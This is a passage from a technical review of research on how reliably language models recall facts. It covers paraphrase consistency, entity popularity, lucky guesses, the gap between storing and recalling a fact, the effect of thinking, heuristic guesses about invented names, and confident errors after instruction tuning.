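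On some questions, guesses succeed much less often. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Each model answered each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, with fixed wording in each language and some randomness in the answers. They labelled a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

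Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. For 91–98% of these, the model never gave the right answer in eight attempts, which implies that it guessed correctly only about 0.25–1% of the time. If guesses in the invented example succeeded 0.5% of the time, conditional consistency for equally robust rare facts would be 0.91 instead of 0.66. Lucky guesses would then explain little of a large drop in consistency on such questions.

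However, a fact that a model often guesses correctly would have been labeled "weak" or "known", so the estimate leaves out the most successful guesses. The weak label was also unreliable. When Aijaz and colleagues sampled new answers, 98.9% of the unknown facts kept their label, but only 59.6% of the weak facts did. Researchers who look for brittle knowledge by collecting facts that a model sometimes gets right will therefore select many of them partly by chance.

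This problem affects how Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define accessible knowledge in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They tested Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, using 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five randomness settings. They counted knowledge as accessible if a model got the original question wrong but answered correctly under any of these conditions. If guesses were independent, a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly would meet this standard 79% of the time on the 30 paraphrases alone.

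On the questions where knowledge counted as accessible, the median share of paraphrases answered correctly was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Choosing at random among six to eight plausible answers would produce about the same rates. The paper also reports that seven existing error-handling methods corrected an average of 30% of the mistakes on such questions, but only 4% of confident mistakes on questions that no condition had fixed. Kim and colleagues take this kind of gap as support for their distinction, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because a guess that sometimes succeeds is also more likely to be right on another attempt.

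### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to report how often rewording a question turns a correct answer into a wrong one at different levels of entity popularity, with lucky guesses excluded. The two closest comparisons, both from 2024, suggest different answers.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied facts that Llama-2 7B got right under one wording and wrong under another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When the prompt asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

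They suspected that a model would have fewer ways to reach a rare fact and would therefore make more of these errors. To check, they sorted about 200 errors by type and by the entity's yearly Wikipedia page views.

| Page views | Wrong entity | Uncertain reply | Irrelevant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
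| Over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |

The type of error did not correlate significantly with popularity. But each row of the table contains about 50 errors, so the table shows what kinds of errors occurred, not how often they occurred at each level of popularity. Errors could have been twice as common for rare facts and the table would look the same.

A separate analysis covered facts with four wordings. The main text reports a weak correlation between lower popularity and more errors, but the appendix reports no significant relationship in the same figure. The figure shows the average success rate over the four wordings, which depends on both how many facts the model can recall and how robust that recall is to rewording.

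Jiang and colleagues inferred from one correct answer that the model had memorised a fact, so they didn't exclude lucky guesses. Their question types included continents, official languages and sports, which are fairly easy to guess. They also examined the model's leading candidate at each layer. At the layer where the correct answer did best, it was the leading candidate in 31% of the failed cases, compared with 78% of the successful ones. In that 31%, the model had apparently found the right answer but then failed to give it. In the other failed cases, the model may have failed to recall the fact, or its one correct answer may have been a guess.

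Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, found a clear difference between popular and rare entities. Their dataset contains 283,455 multiple-choice questions, each of which can be asked about two entities of the same kind, one with many recorded relationships in the database DBpedia and one with few. The wording is identical except for the name, so the comparison avoids the differences in question type that complicate many other tests.

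The researchers questioned a model again if it had answered correctly but seemed unsure, or had answered incorrectly but seemed confident. In this second round, the model had to judge whether each of four statements was true, and it got credit only if it judged all four correctly. The table shows accuracy after each round and the net loss as a share of the first-round score.

| Model | Popular, first round | Popular, second round | Net loss | Rare, first round | Rare, second round | Net loss |
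|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 79.9% | 15% | 86.5% | 55.9% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8% | 71.0% | 16% | 72.8% | 38.3% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 79.7% | 72.2% | 9% | 69.1% | 55.0% | 20% |
| Llama-3 8B | 75.6% | 65.1% | 14% | 61.0% | 43.7% | 28% |

Every model lost a larger share of its score on rare entities than on popular ones. Random guessing could explain much of this for the weaker models. If Llama-3 8B picked at random among four options whenever it had not learned the answer, lucky guesses would make up 11% of its correct answers about popular entities and 21% of those about rare ones. For GPT-4o, the figures would be 2% and 5%, far too low to explain its 35% loss.

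GPT-4o's correct answers may still have included educated guesses. Human reviewers found clues to the answer in about 9% of the valid questions they sampled, even though the researchers had tried to exclude such questions, like "Where did the Sydney O-Class Tram operate?" The second round was also harder than a paraphrase, since a model that judges each of the four statements correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 66% of the time.

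The main weakness is that the second round left out correct answers that the model was confident about. Models were less confident about rare entities, so a larger share of their correct answers about them was probably retested. Rare entities would then lose more correct answers even if the retest were equally hard for both groups. The results show that models have a less secure grasp of rare entities overall, but retesting every correct answer with ordinary paraphrases would measure fragility better.

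### What happens when something else disturbs the model?

Theory suggests that rare facts are more fragile. Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have separate dimensions for, so concepts interfere with one another. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) argues that frequent concepts are strong enough to be recalled consistently despite this interference, while rare ones are near or below the threshold for this. A model might recall facts near the threshold under some wordings and not others. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that rare facts are especially hard to recall.

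The paper's evidence is that recall quality follows an S-shaped curve as a concept's strength rises relative to the interference. But average recall could follow the same curve if each fact were either fully known or unknown, and the share of known facts rose with frequency. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that recall of an individual rare fact is unreliable.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested how fragile individual facts are by damaging models instead of rewording questions. They used eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Some of the damage was random, such as adding noise to a model's weights or deleting layers. The rest came from standard methods for making models smaller, which remove weights or store them less precisely.

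They considered only facts the undamaged model had answered correctly. For capital cities, they kept a country only if the model had answered every question about it correctly, which should have removed many lucky guesses. They then measured how often each fact survived the damage and compared this with how often the country and its capital appeared together in a large public collection of training text.

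Facts that appeared more often survived better in all eight models, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. On science questions, the correlation between survival and the frequency of the answer was 0.38. The correlation was only 0.08 on a control task in which the model looked up codes given in the prompt, so frequency seems to matter mainly when the model has to recall the answer.

In questions about capitals, correct answers survived better when the capital was mentioned more often, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 after holding the country's frequency constant. The country's frequency had little effect once the capital's was held constant (−0.22 to 0.18). A fact about an obscure person could therefore be fairly robust if the answer is a famous university. Most tests of rare entities classify questions by the entity they ask about, so they could miss the effect of the answer's frequency.

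All the entities here were countries, which are famous by the standards of PopQA, so the result may not apply to obscure people or films. Guessing could also explain part of the effect. When damaged models named the wrong capital, it was usually one that appeared more often than the right one. A model that shifts towards common answers will sometimes be right by luck when the correct answer is common, which would make common answers look more durable.

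An earlier study of compression found that models kept their knowledge of obscure entities better than that of popular ones. Wang and Bagci attribute this to the study's design, which grouped facts by the popularity of the entity in the question and included facts the original model hadn't known. A model can't lose knowledge it never had, so including those facts makes knowledge of obscure entities look more robust than it is.

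*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* reports a different result from updating one fact at a time in a model and then testing related facts. In all four models tested, related facts with popular answers were more likely to flip from correct to incorrect than those with obscure answers. This needn't contradict the compression results, because an update mainly disturbs related facts, and a popular answer is connected to many of them, while noise or compression affects the whole network. Some of the difference may also arise because models start out knowing more of the popular facts and so have more accuracy to lose.

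*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers replaced a fact in a model with a new one, the edit was more vulnerable to rephrasing if the original fact was popular. The paper also found that models remember less popular facts more weakly, so a likely explanation is that the popular facts were stored firmly enough to return when the wording changed. In that case, the failed edits are a sign that popular facts are robust, even though returning to the original fact counts as an error after an edit.

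## Do models store rare facts that they fail to recall?

Rewording a question might turn more correct answers into wrong ones when the entity is rare, because models have stored the facts but can't always recall them. Testing this requires evidence of storage other than answers to ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues used the text from which the model probably learned the fact. If the model can complete that passage but can't answer a question about the fact, they conclude that it has stored the fact but failed to recall it.

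### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

The WikiProfile test contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test storage. In one, the model gets the passage up to Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage and then has to answer who the bassist was. The passages average 116 words. The model counts as having stored the fact if it passes either one.

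Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to the source and one in a conversational style. The other two reverse the question, naming Paterson and asking for the band, again in two wordings. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and passed a question if it gave more right answers than wrong ones. Thinking here means writing intermediate text before answering. The models did the storage tasks without thinking, because it might let them work out answers they hadn't stored. They answered the recall questions both with and without it.

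| Model | Facts stored | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The three strongest models in the table stored nearly all the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they failed at least one recall question for 28–38% of them.

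Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all facts that it had stored and could recall, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Recall accounts for roughly 85% of that difference and storage for the rest.

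The recall gap was larger than the storage gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had stored far fewer facts.

This is the best evidence so far for the brittle-knowledge hypothesis, but it covers only fairly prominent facts. Every entity has a Wikipedia page, and the researchers dropped a fact if a web search turned up several possible answers to one of its questions. The high storage rates may not hold for more obscure entities.

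### What makes up the recall gap?

Some of the recall failures occur only on reversed questions, which ask for different information instead of paraphrasing the original question. A model that can name the bassist but not the band is therefore not inconsistent in the sense used here. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for about 65%. Excluding the reversed questions would cut its failures by about half. Across the larger models, 40–50% of failures involved only the reversed questions, and another 15–30% involved both directions.

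Reversed questions may be especially hard for rare entities. The answer to a reversed question is often the title of the page, so for a rarely viewed page the model has to produce a rare name. Wang and Bagci's experiments suggest that this matters, since facts survived compression better when the answer was common. But Calderon and colleagues don't report the popularity gap separately for forward and reversed questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from reversal.

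Models did much better when they only had to recognise the answer. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a model might pick the right option because it associates the two names, without knowing exactly how they are related.

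Another possible cause is that the model no longer has the passage. A passage may help a model retrieve a stored fact because it resembles the training text, but it also contains clues that could help the model guess. The researchers tried to choose answers that the passage didn't give away. Gemma 3 1B passed a storage task for only 14% of the facts, so the passages can't make many answers obvious, but a stronger model could infer more. WikiProfile would count each successful guess as a stored fact, and then as a recall failure if the model couldn't answer without the passage. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by testing models with passages about events that occurred after their training ended.

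The scoring rules also exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage tasks but all four recall questions. GPT-5's success in one direction was almost independent of its success in the other. Multiplying its pass rates for the two directions gives 61%, close to the 65% that it actually scored for passing both. If the same were true of Gemini-3-Pro for both groups of facts, it would pass each direction for about 92% of the popular facts and 80% of the rare ones, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of the 21 for both directions together.

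The lenient storage rule has the opposite effect, narrowing the gap between popular and rare facts. If the two storage tasks were independent, Gemini-3-Pro would pass each one for about 93% of popular facts and 77% of rare facts, a gap of 16 points instead of 5. The tasks share a passage, so a model probably tends to pass or fail both, which would make the true gap per task smaller than 16 points. Still, the rules could account for a good part of the contrast.

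But they don't explain all the failures. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had stored.

### Wording made no detectable difference on average

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in how well models answered questions worded close to the source and questions worded less closely. They ran 104 tests, one for each combination of 13 models, thinking on or off, and four kinds of question (direct or reversed, open or multiple-choice), and corrected for the number of tests. If models could recall facts only in the words they learned them from, they should have done better on the questions close to the source.

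This is good evidence against a large average effect of wording, and it deserves as much weight as the popularity gap. But it doesn't show that individual answers were stable, because the tests compared overall pass rates for the two wordings. Gains on some facts can cancel losses on others, as they did in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

The tests could also have missed a modest average effect, because correcting for so many comparisons means each one needs stronger evidence to count as significant. If the tests treated the two wordings as independent samples, they could have missed an isolated difference of about five percentage points. They also combined popular and rare facts, so an effect limited to rare facts would have looked smaller.

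Calculating conditional consistency between the two direct questions for each popularity group could settle the matter more directly. Calderon and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their data would allow it. Because each result is based on eight answers, random variation and lucky guesses would have less influence than in most studies.

### Do facts stay tied to the text they came from?

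Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall depends on how closely a question matches the conditions under which the model learned the fact. Rare facts appear in fewer texts, and so probably in fewer phrasings and contexts, which could make them harder to recall when a question uses different ones. Their low frequency could also make them harder to recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. Researchers have to control the training text to separate the effects of variety and frequency.

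An early experiment of this kind found a very large effect of variety. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography included facts such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

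| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording but the same sentence order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording but different sentence orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different sentence orders | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly, so they had stored the facts in some form. To find out what went wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from a model's internal activity as it read a biography. The classifier predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person. For models trained on varied biographies, the classifier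 could predict all six facts almost as soon as the person's name appeared.

This resembles the pattern in WikiProfile, where models could often complete a passage but not answer a question that gave only part of the passage's information. It also suggests that the context around a fact can matter more than its exact phrasing, since reordering sentences helped more than rewording them.

However, another result from the same study weakens the explanation for rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and tested the model on people who still had only one. Accuracy on those people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help. Real training text contains many varied biographies of famous people, so a model may learn from them how to store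 facts about obscure people in a usable way.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) offers similar evidence. Models trained on text with little variety generalised poorly, but they could do better on the same text with components taken from a model trained on more varied text, specifically those that convert words into internal representations and back.

### Learning to retrieve as a separate skill

A failure to answer may also mean that the model learned the fact only weakly. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 invented country–capital pairs. One copy saw the pairs only as statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other also saw them in four more forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then received identical training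 on 1,000 new pairs, written only as statements. The table shows how often each copy correctly completed different prompts about the new pairs.

| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
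| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0% | 22.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well in the original form, but the first copy couldn't produce them after most of the unfamiliar prompts. Training it four times as long on the new facts didn't help with the "- Capital of X:" prompt. The first copy had still stored the facts. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state produced by the original form, accuracy on this prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size had no effect.

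This shows that a model can store a fact and fail to recall it because of the wording. But the skill of recalling facts also transferred from some facts to others. Earlier training on currencies raised average accuracy on two of the difficult prompts from about 1% to 94%, and earlier training on wrong capitals raised it to 68%. Current chat models have had a lot of practice answering questions, so they should also be able to recall rare facts when asked in common ways. The low scores for "X's capital is" show that practice with some forms doesn't carry over to all others.

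The end of the prompt mattered most. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, changing the end of the "- Capital of X:" prompt from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%, while adding an unrelated passage before the prompts didn't change which ones worked. This might help explain why wording made no average difference in WikiProfile. Both wordings there were questions the model had to reply to, so the text immediately before the answer had a similar form in each.

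Jang and colleagues gave every new fact the same amount of training, so their results show that recall can depend on wording but not whether this effect is stronger for rare facts. They used small models, mostly Pythia-410M, though the main contrast also appeared in other model families.

### Does varied wording help in realistic training?

Experiments closer to ordinary training have found smaller benefits from paraphrases. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into OLMo-7B's training data. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either as identical copies or as paraphrases. The researchers tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct words in test sentences.

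Identical copies raised this probability more at first, but the model also forgot faster, and the two methods ended at similar levels. On reworded test sentences, paraphrases slowed forgetting by 17% when the researchers started from an early version of the model, by 8% from a middle version, and not at all from a late version.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrases helped only when the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, was smaller. This may explain why the two earlier studies reached different conclusions.

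Their own experiments used scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' training data ended. In a setup that closely followed the original training of OLMo-2 7B, repeating the documents raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about their facts from 34.3% to 37.2%, and adding nine paraphrases of each document raised it only to 37.5%. Replacing the documents with textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about the same material raised it to 42.3%. A model may therefore use a fact more easily after seeing it explained in different ways, and famous entities probably get more of this kind of coverage.

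Varied examples also helped when a model learned facts one after another. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned 20 invented facts in sequence. In a replication with a second set of facts, it then correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 facts when trained on a repeated statement of each, and 36.8% when trained on varied examples. The questions included paraphrases, applications and combinations of the facts, so the result isn't limited to rewording.

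Chang and colleagues also offer a different explanation for poor recall of rare facts. In their experiments, each encounter with a fact raised its probability slightly, and the gain faded until the next encounter. If encounters are too far apart, the gains never add up to enough for the model to produce the fact. Such a fact would be partly stored. The model might give the right answer after a long passage but a more common answer after a short question.

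WikiProfile would classify a weakly learned fact like this as stored but not recalled, even though the underlying problem is the weak learning. The model could also answer correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, even if the fact isn't tied to a particular phrasing.

### How thinking affects recall

Models recall more of the facts they store when they think before answering. In WikiProfile, thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between the two from 21 points to 12.5. But rare facts had more room for improvement, and thinking recovered a smaller share of the ones that the model had stored but not recalled (about 55%, compared with 73% for popular facts).

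GPT-5's recall also improved on reversed questions, rising by 19 points compared with 12 on direct questions, which nearly closed the gap between the two.

Some of the apparent recovery could come from giving models a second attempt, since the researchers counted a fact as recovered if the model passed with thinking after failing without it. But in models trained to think, such as GPT-5, thinking also increased the share of questions they answered correctly nearly every time, which a second attempt wouldn't do. When prompted to reason step by step, the larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right consistently, as if they were trying more guesses.

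*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why thinking helps models answer questions that need no reasoning. The researchers collected up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions from three models, with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the models were more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, and they often gained even more over many attempts. Some of the gain over many attempts could come from more varied guesses, but the researchers also found two ways that thinking improves recall.

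The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original thinking. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simple questions about entities. The phrase helped less when it was used only once or repeated at very long lengths, and it never helped as much as real thinking.

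The second is recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. It did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it received a list of the first nine.

Models don't necessarily make full use of these mechanisms by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four models trained to reason didn't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training with rewards could improve this reasoning.

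Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer if the facts it recalls are false. On the simple questions about entities, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false intermediate facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Models have fewer related facts to draw on for rare entities and may generate more false ones. This could be why thinking recovered a smaller share of the rare facts in WikiProfile.

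## Can a model be consistent about an entity it knows nothing about?

Models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored, but they can also give consistent answers about entities they have stored nothing about. The second case is hard to study with real entities because the model's training data may mention them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) avoids this problem by using invented names.

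### Stable answers about invented names

Their method, PrISM, sorts the ways in which a model completes a sentence. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and to two sizes of Llama 2, from 2023. It has four categories:

- Generic language modelling: the model continues ordinary text without stating a fact.
- Guesswork: the model names something of the right type, such as a city, but only under one wording. GPT-2 XL completed "Joseph Clay was originally from" with "Ohio", although the correct answer was Philadelphia.
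- Heuristics recall: the prediction is stable across wordings, but a cue in the name or the sentence can explain it.
- Exact fact recall: the prediction is stable and correct, no cue explains it, and the entity has enough Wikipedia page views that the model has probably memorised the fact.

The wordings came from ParaRel and covered seven types of fact, with 5 to 16 wordings each. A prediction counted as stable if it was among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings. This is looser than requiring the same answer every time. A birthplace had to be in the top three for all five available wordings, but a country of origin had to be there for only 5 of 16.

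For the heuristics category, the researchers generated 2,000 names of people, half in a fantasy style and the rest German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese. They also generated names of towns, bands, companies and creative works, and removed any that matched an entry in Wikidata. The models could not have memorised a fact about Serok Nuvrome, because he doesn't exist. Yet GPT-2 XL had "Ukraine" among its top three predictions for his citizenship under six of seven wordings.

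GPT-2 XL made stable predictions with exactly one type of cue for 1,868 made-up facts, Llama 2 7B for 1,960 and Llama 2 13B for 2,062. These were roughly 18–19% of the combinations of an entity and a type of fact, which numbered about 10,600 before the researchers removed duplicates. The full rate of stable predictions was higher, because the dataset leaves out those with several cues or none.

### What the guesses rely on

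Saynova and colleagues looked for three cues:

| Cue | Test for the cue | Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name suggests a place | Ask the model where the name is common | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of ... | Japan |
| The name contains the answer | Look for matching text | Limanaga, the capital city of ... | Lim |
| The sentence suggests an answer | Replace the name with "he", "she" or "it" | Balo Windhair has a citizenship of ... | Canada |

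The Canada prediction is a default answer. Canada is also a likely completion for GPT-2 XL when the sentence starts with "he" or "she", so the prediction requires no information about the person.

The Japan prediction shows how a model can guess a nationality from a surname. GPT-2 XL's training text presumably describes many people with names like Hirashima as Japanese. The model listed Japan when the researchers asked where the name was common, but not when they replaced the name with a pronoun. A paraphrase keeps the name, so the model can make the same guess however the question is worded.

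Suppose ten real but obscure people have this surname, and nine are citizens of Japan and one is a citizen of Brazil. A model that always answers "Japan" would score 90% on both accuracy and strict accuracy, and 100% on both answer consistency and conditional consistency, even if it had stored no facts about any of these people.

Correct answers like these may be common in research on factual recall. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies of recall had used. For 510 of them (42%), a cue in the name or sentence could explain the correct answer, though the model may not have used it.

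The tests for cues also miss some guesses. GPT-2 XL associated the invented person Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, but none of the three tests caught this. Even one of the examples of exact recall may have been guessed from a name. GPT-2 XL predicted under seven wordings that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname.

The model seems to produce stable guesses differently from how it recalls facts. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the entity's name to the end of the sentence, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 80% for recalled facts. It hardly fell for guesses based on names, and it rose for default answers.

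### Can training teach a model to decline instead?

Most models of that period rarely declined to answer, but developers can train newer ones to say "I don't know". Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that a strong cue can undermine this training. They trained small models on invented biographies, varying the probability that a person's surname determined facts such as birthplace and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about known people and decline questions about unknown ones.

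As the link between surnames and facts grew stronger, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in four larger models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA. The models repeated their answers more often over ten attempts when the entities in the question and the answer tended to appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models could be guessing by association, but entities that appear together are also more likely to be the right match, so correct answers could contribute to the trend.

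### Repeated and confident errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

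These mistakes also differed between models. Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If obvious cues in the questions caused most of the errors, we might expect more overlap, although the larger model probably knew many of the answers.

Self-consistent errors are hard to detect by checking whether a model's answers vary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one method that does this scored 0.82–0.92 at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors. This follows largely from the definition, since identical answers have almost no variation to measure.

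Chat training seems to make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compared five base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. It used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

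| Model | Confident errors, base version | Confident errors, instruction version | Share of the instruction version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times more common after instruction training. The paper's tables disagree on some details, including whether the training raised or lowered accuracy, but they all show a large increase. The chat format explains only part of this increase. In three pairs of models, the instruction-trained version still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as its counterpart when both received plain question-and-answer prompts.

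On PopQA, these confident errors were concentrated among moderately to very obscure entities (10 to 10,000 monthly page views), not especially among the most obscure ones. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors came back unchanged. We would expect answers with such high probabilities to repeat often. The researchers repeated the questions without rewording them, so this figure doesn't measure consistency across paraphrases.

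They also checked how close the models came to the right answer. For a sample of confident errors, they found the rank of the correct answer's first token among all the tokens the model could have produced first.

| Model and questions | Median rank of the correct token | Correct token ranked below 100th |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 8% |
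| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 6% |

On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, the correct answer often ranked close to the top, but on PopQA it usually ranked much lower. A token can even rank 42nd out of Mistral's 32,768 just because another plausible answer starts with it. Many confident errors about rare entities therefore look more like guesses than failures to recall a stored fact. But the ranks come from a single wording of each question, and another wording might have brought out the fact, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

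### Do models guess popular answers?

A model might also guess by choosing a famous name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests this with four-option questions, keeping the question and the correct answer fixed while changing how popular the wrong options are. When every wrong option was more popular than the correct one, there was a correlation of −0.86, averaged over 22 models, between being right and choosing a popular option. The design nearly guarantees a strong negative correlation, because every possible mistake is then a popular choice. Accuracy is a better test of whether popularity draws models away from the correct answer:

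| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the correct answer | One very popular, two moderately popular | All less popular than the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | – | 67.3% |
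| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | – | 64.6% |

When all the wrong options were more popular than the correct answer, Claude and Gemini were about nine percentage points less accurate than when all were less popular. The four smaller models showed no such drop, possibly because some famous names were so unrelated to the question that they were easy to rule out. But these models were 3–6 points less accurate with one very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones than with random options.

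In another version, the correct option was "None of the above". Models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. That leaves about 27% for each of the two obscure names, so models preferred the popular name only modestly.

Five models were also retested on questions they had answered correctly without options, this time with three wrong options that were more popular than the correct answer. They answered only 52% correctly. We don't have the same figure for less popular options, so we can't tell how many of the errors were due to popularity. But the result does show that a model can get a multiple-choice question wrong even when it can recall the fact without options.

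These experiments didn't test reworded questions. Rewording a question wouldn't change how popular each option is, so a preference for popular options would tend to make a model's mistakes more consistent across paraphrases.

### Scattered answers and refusals

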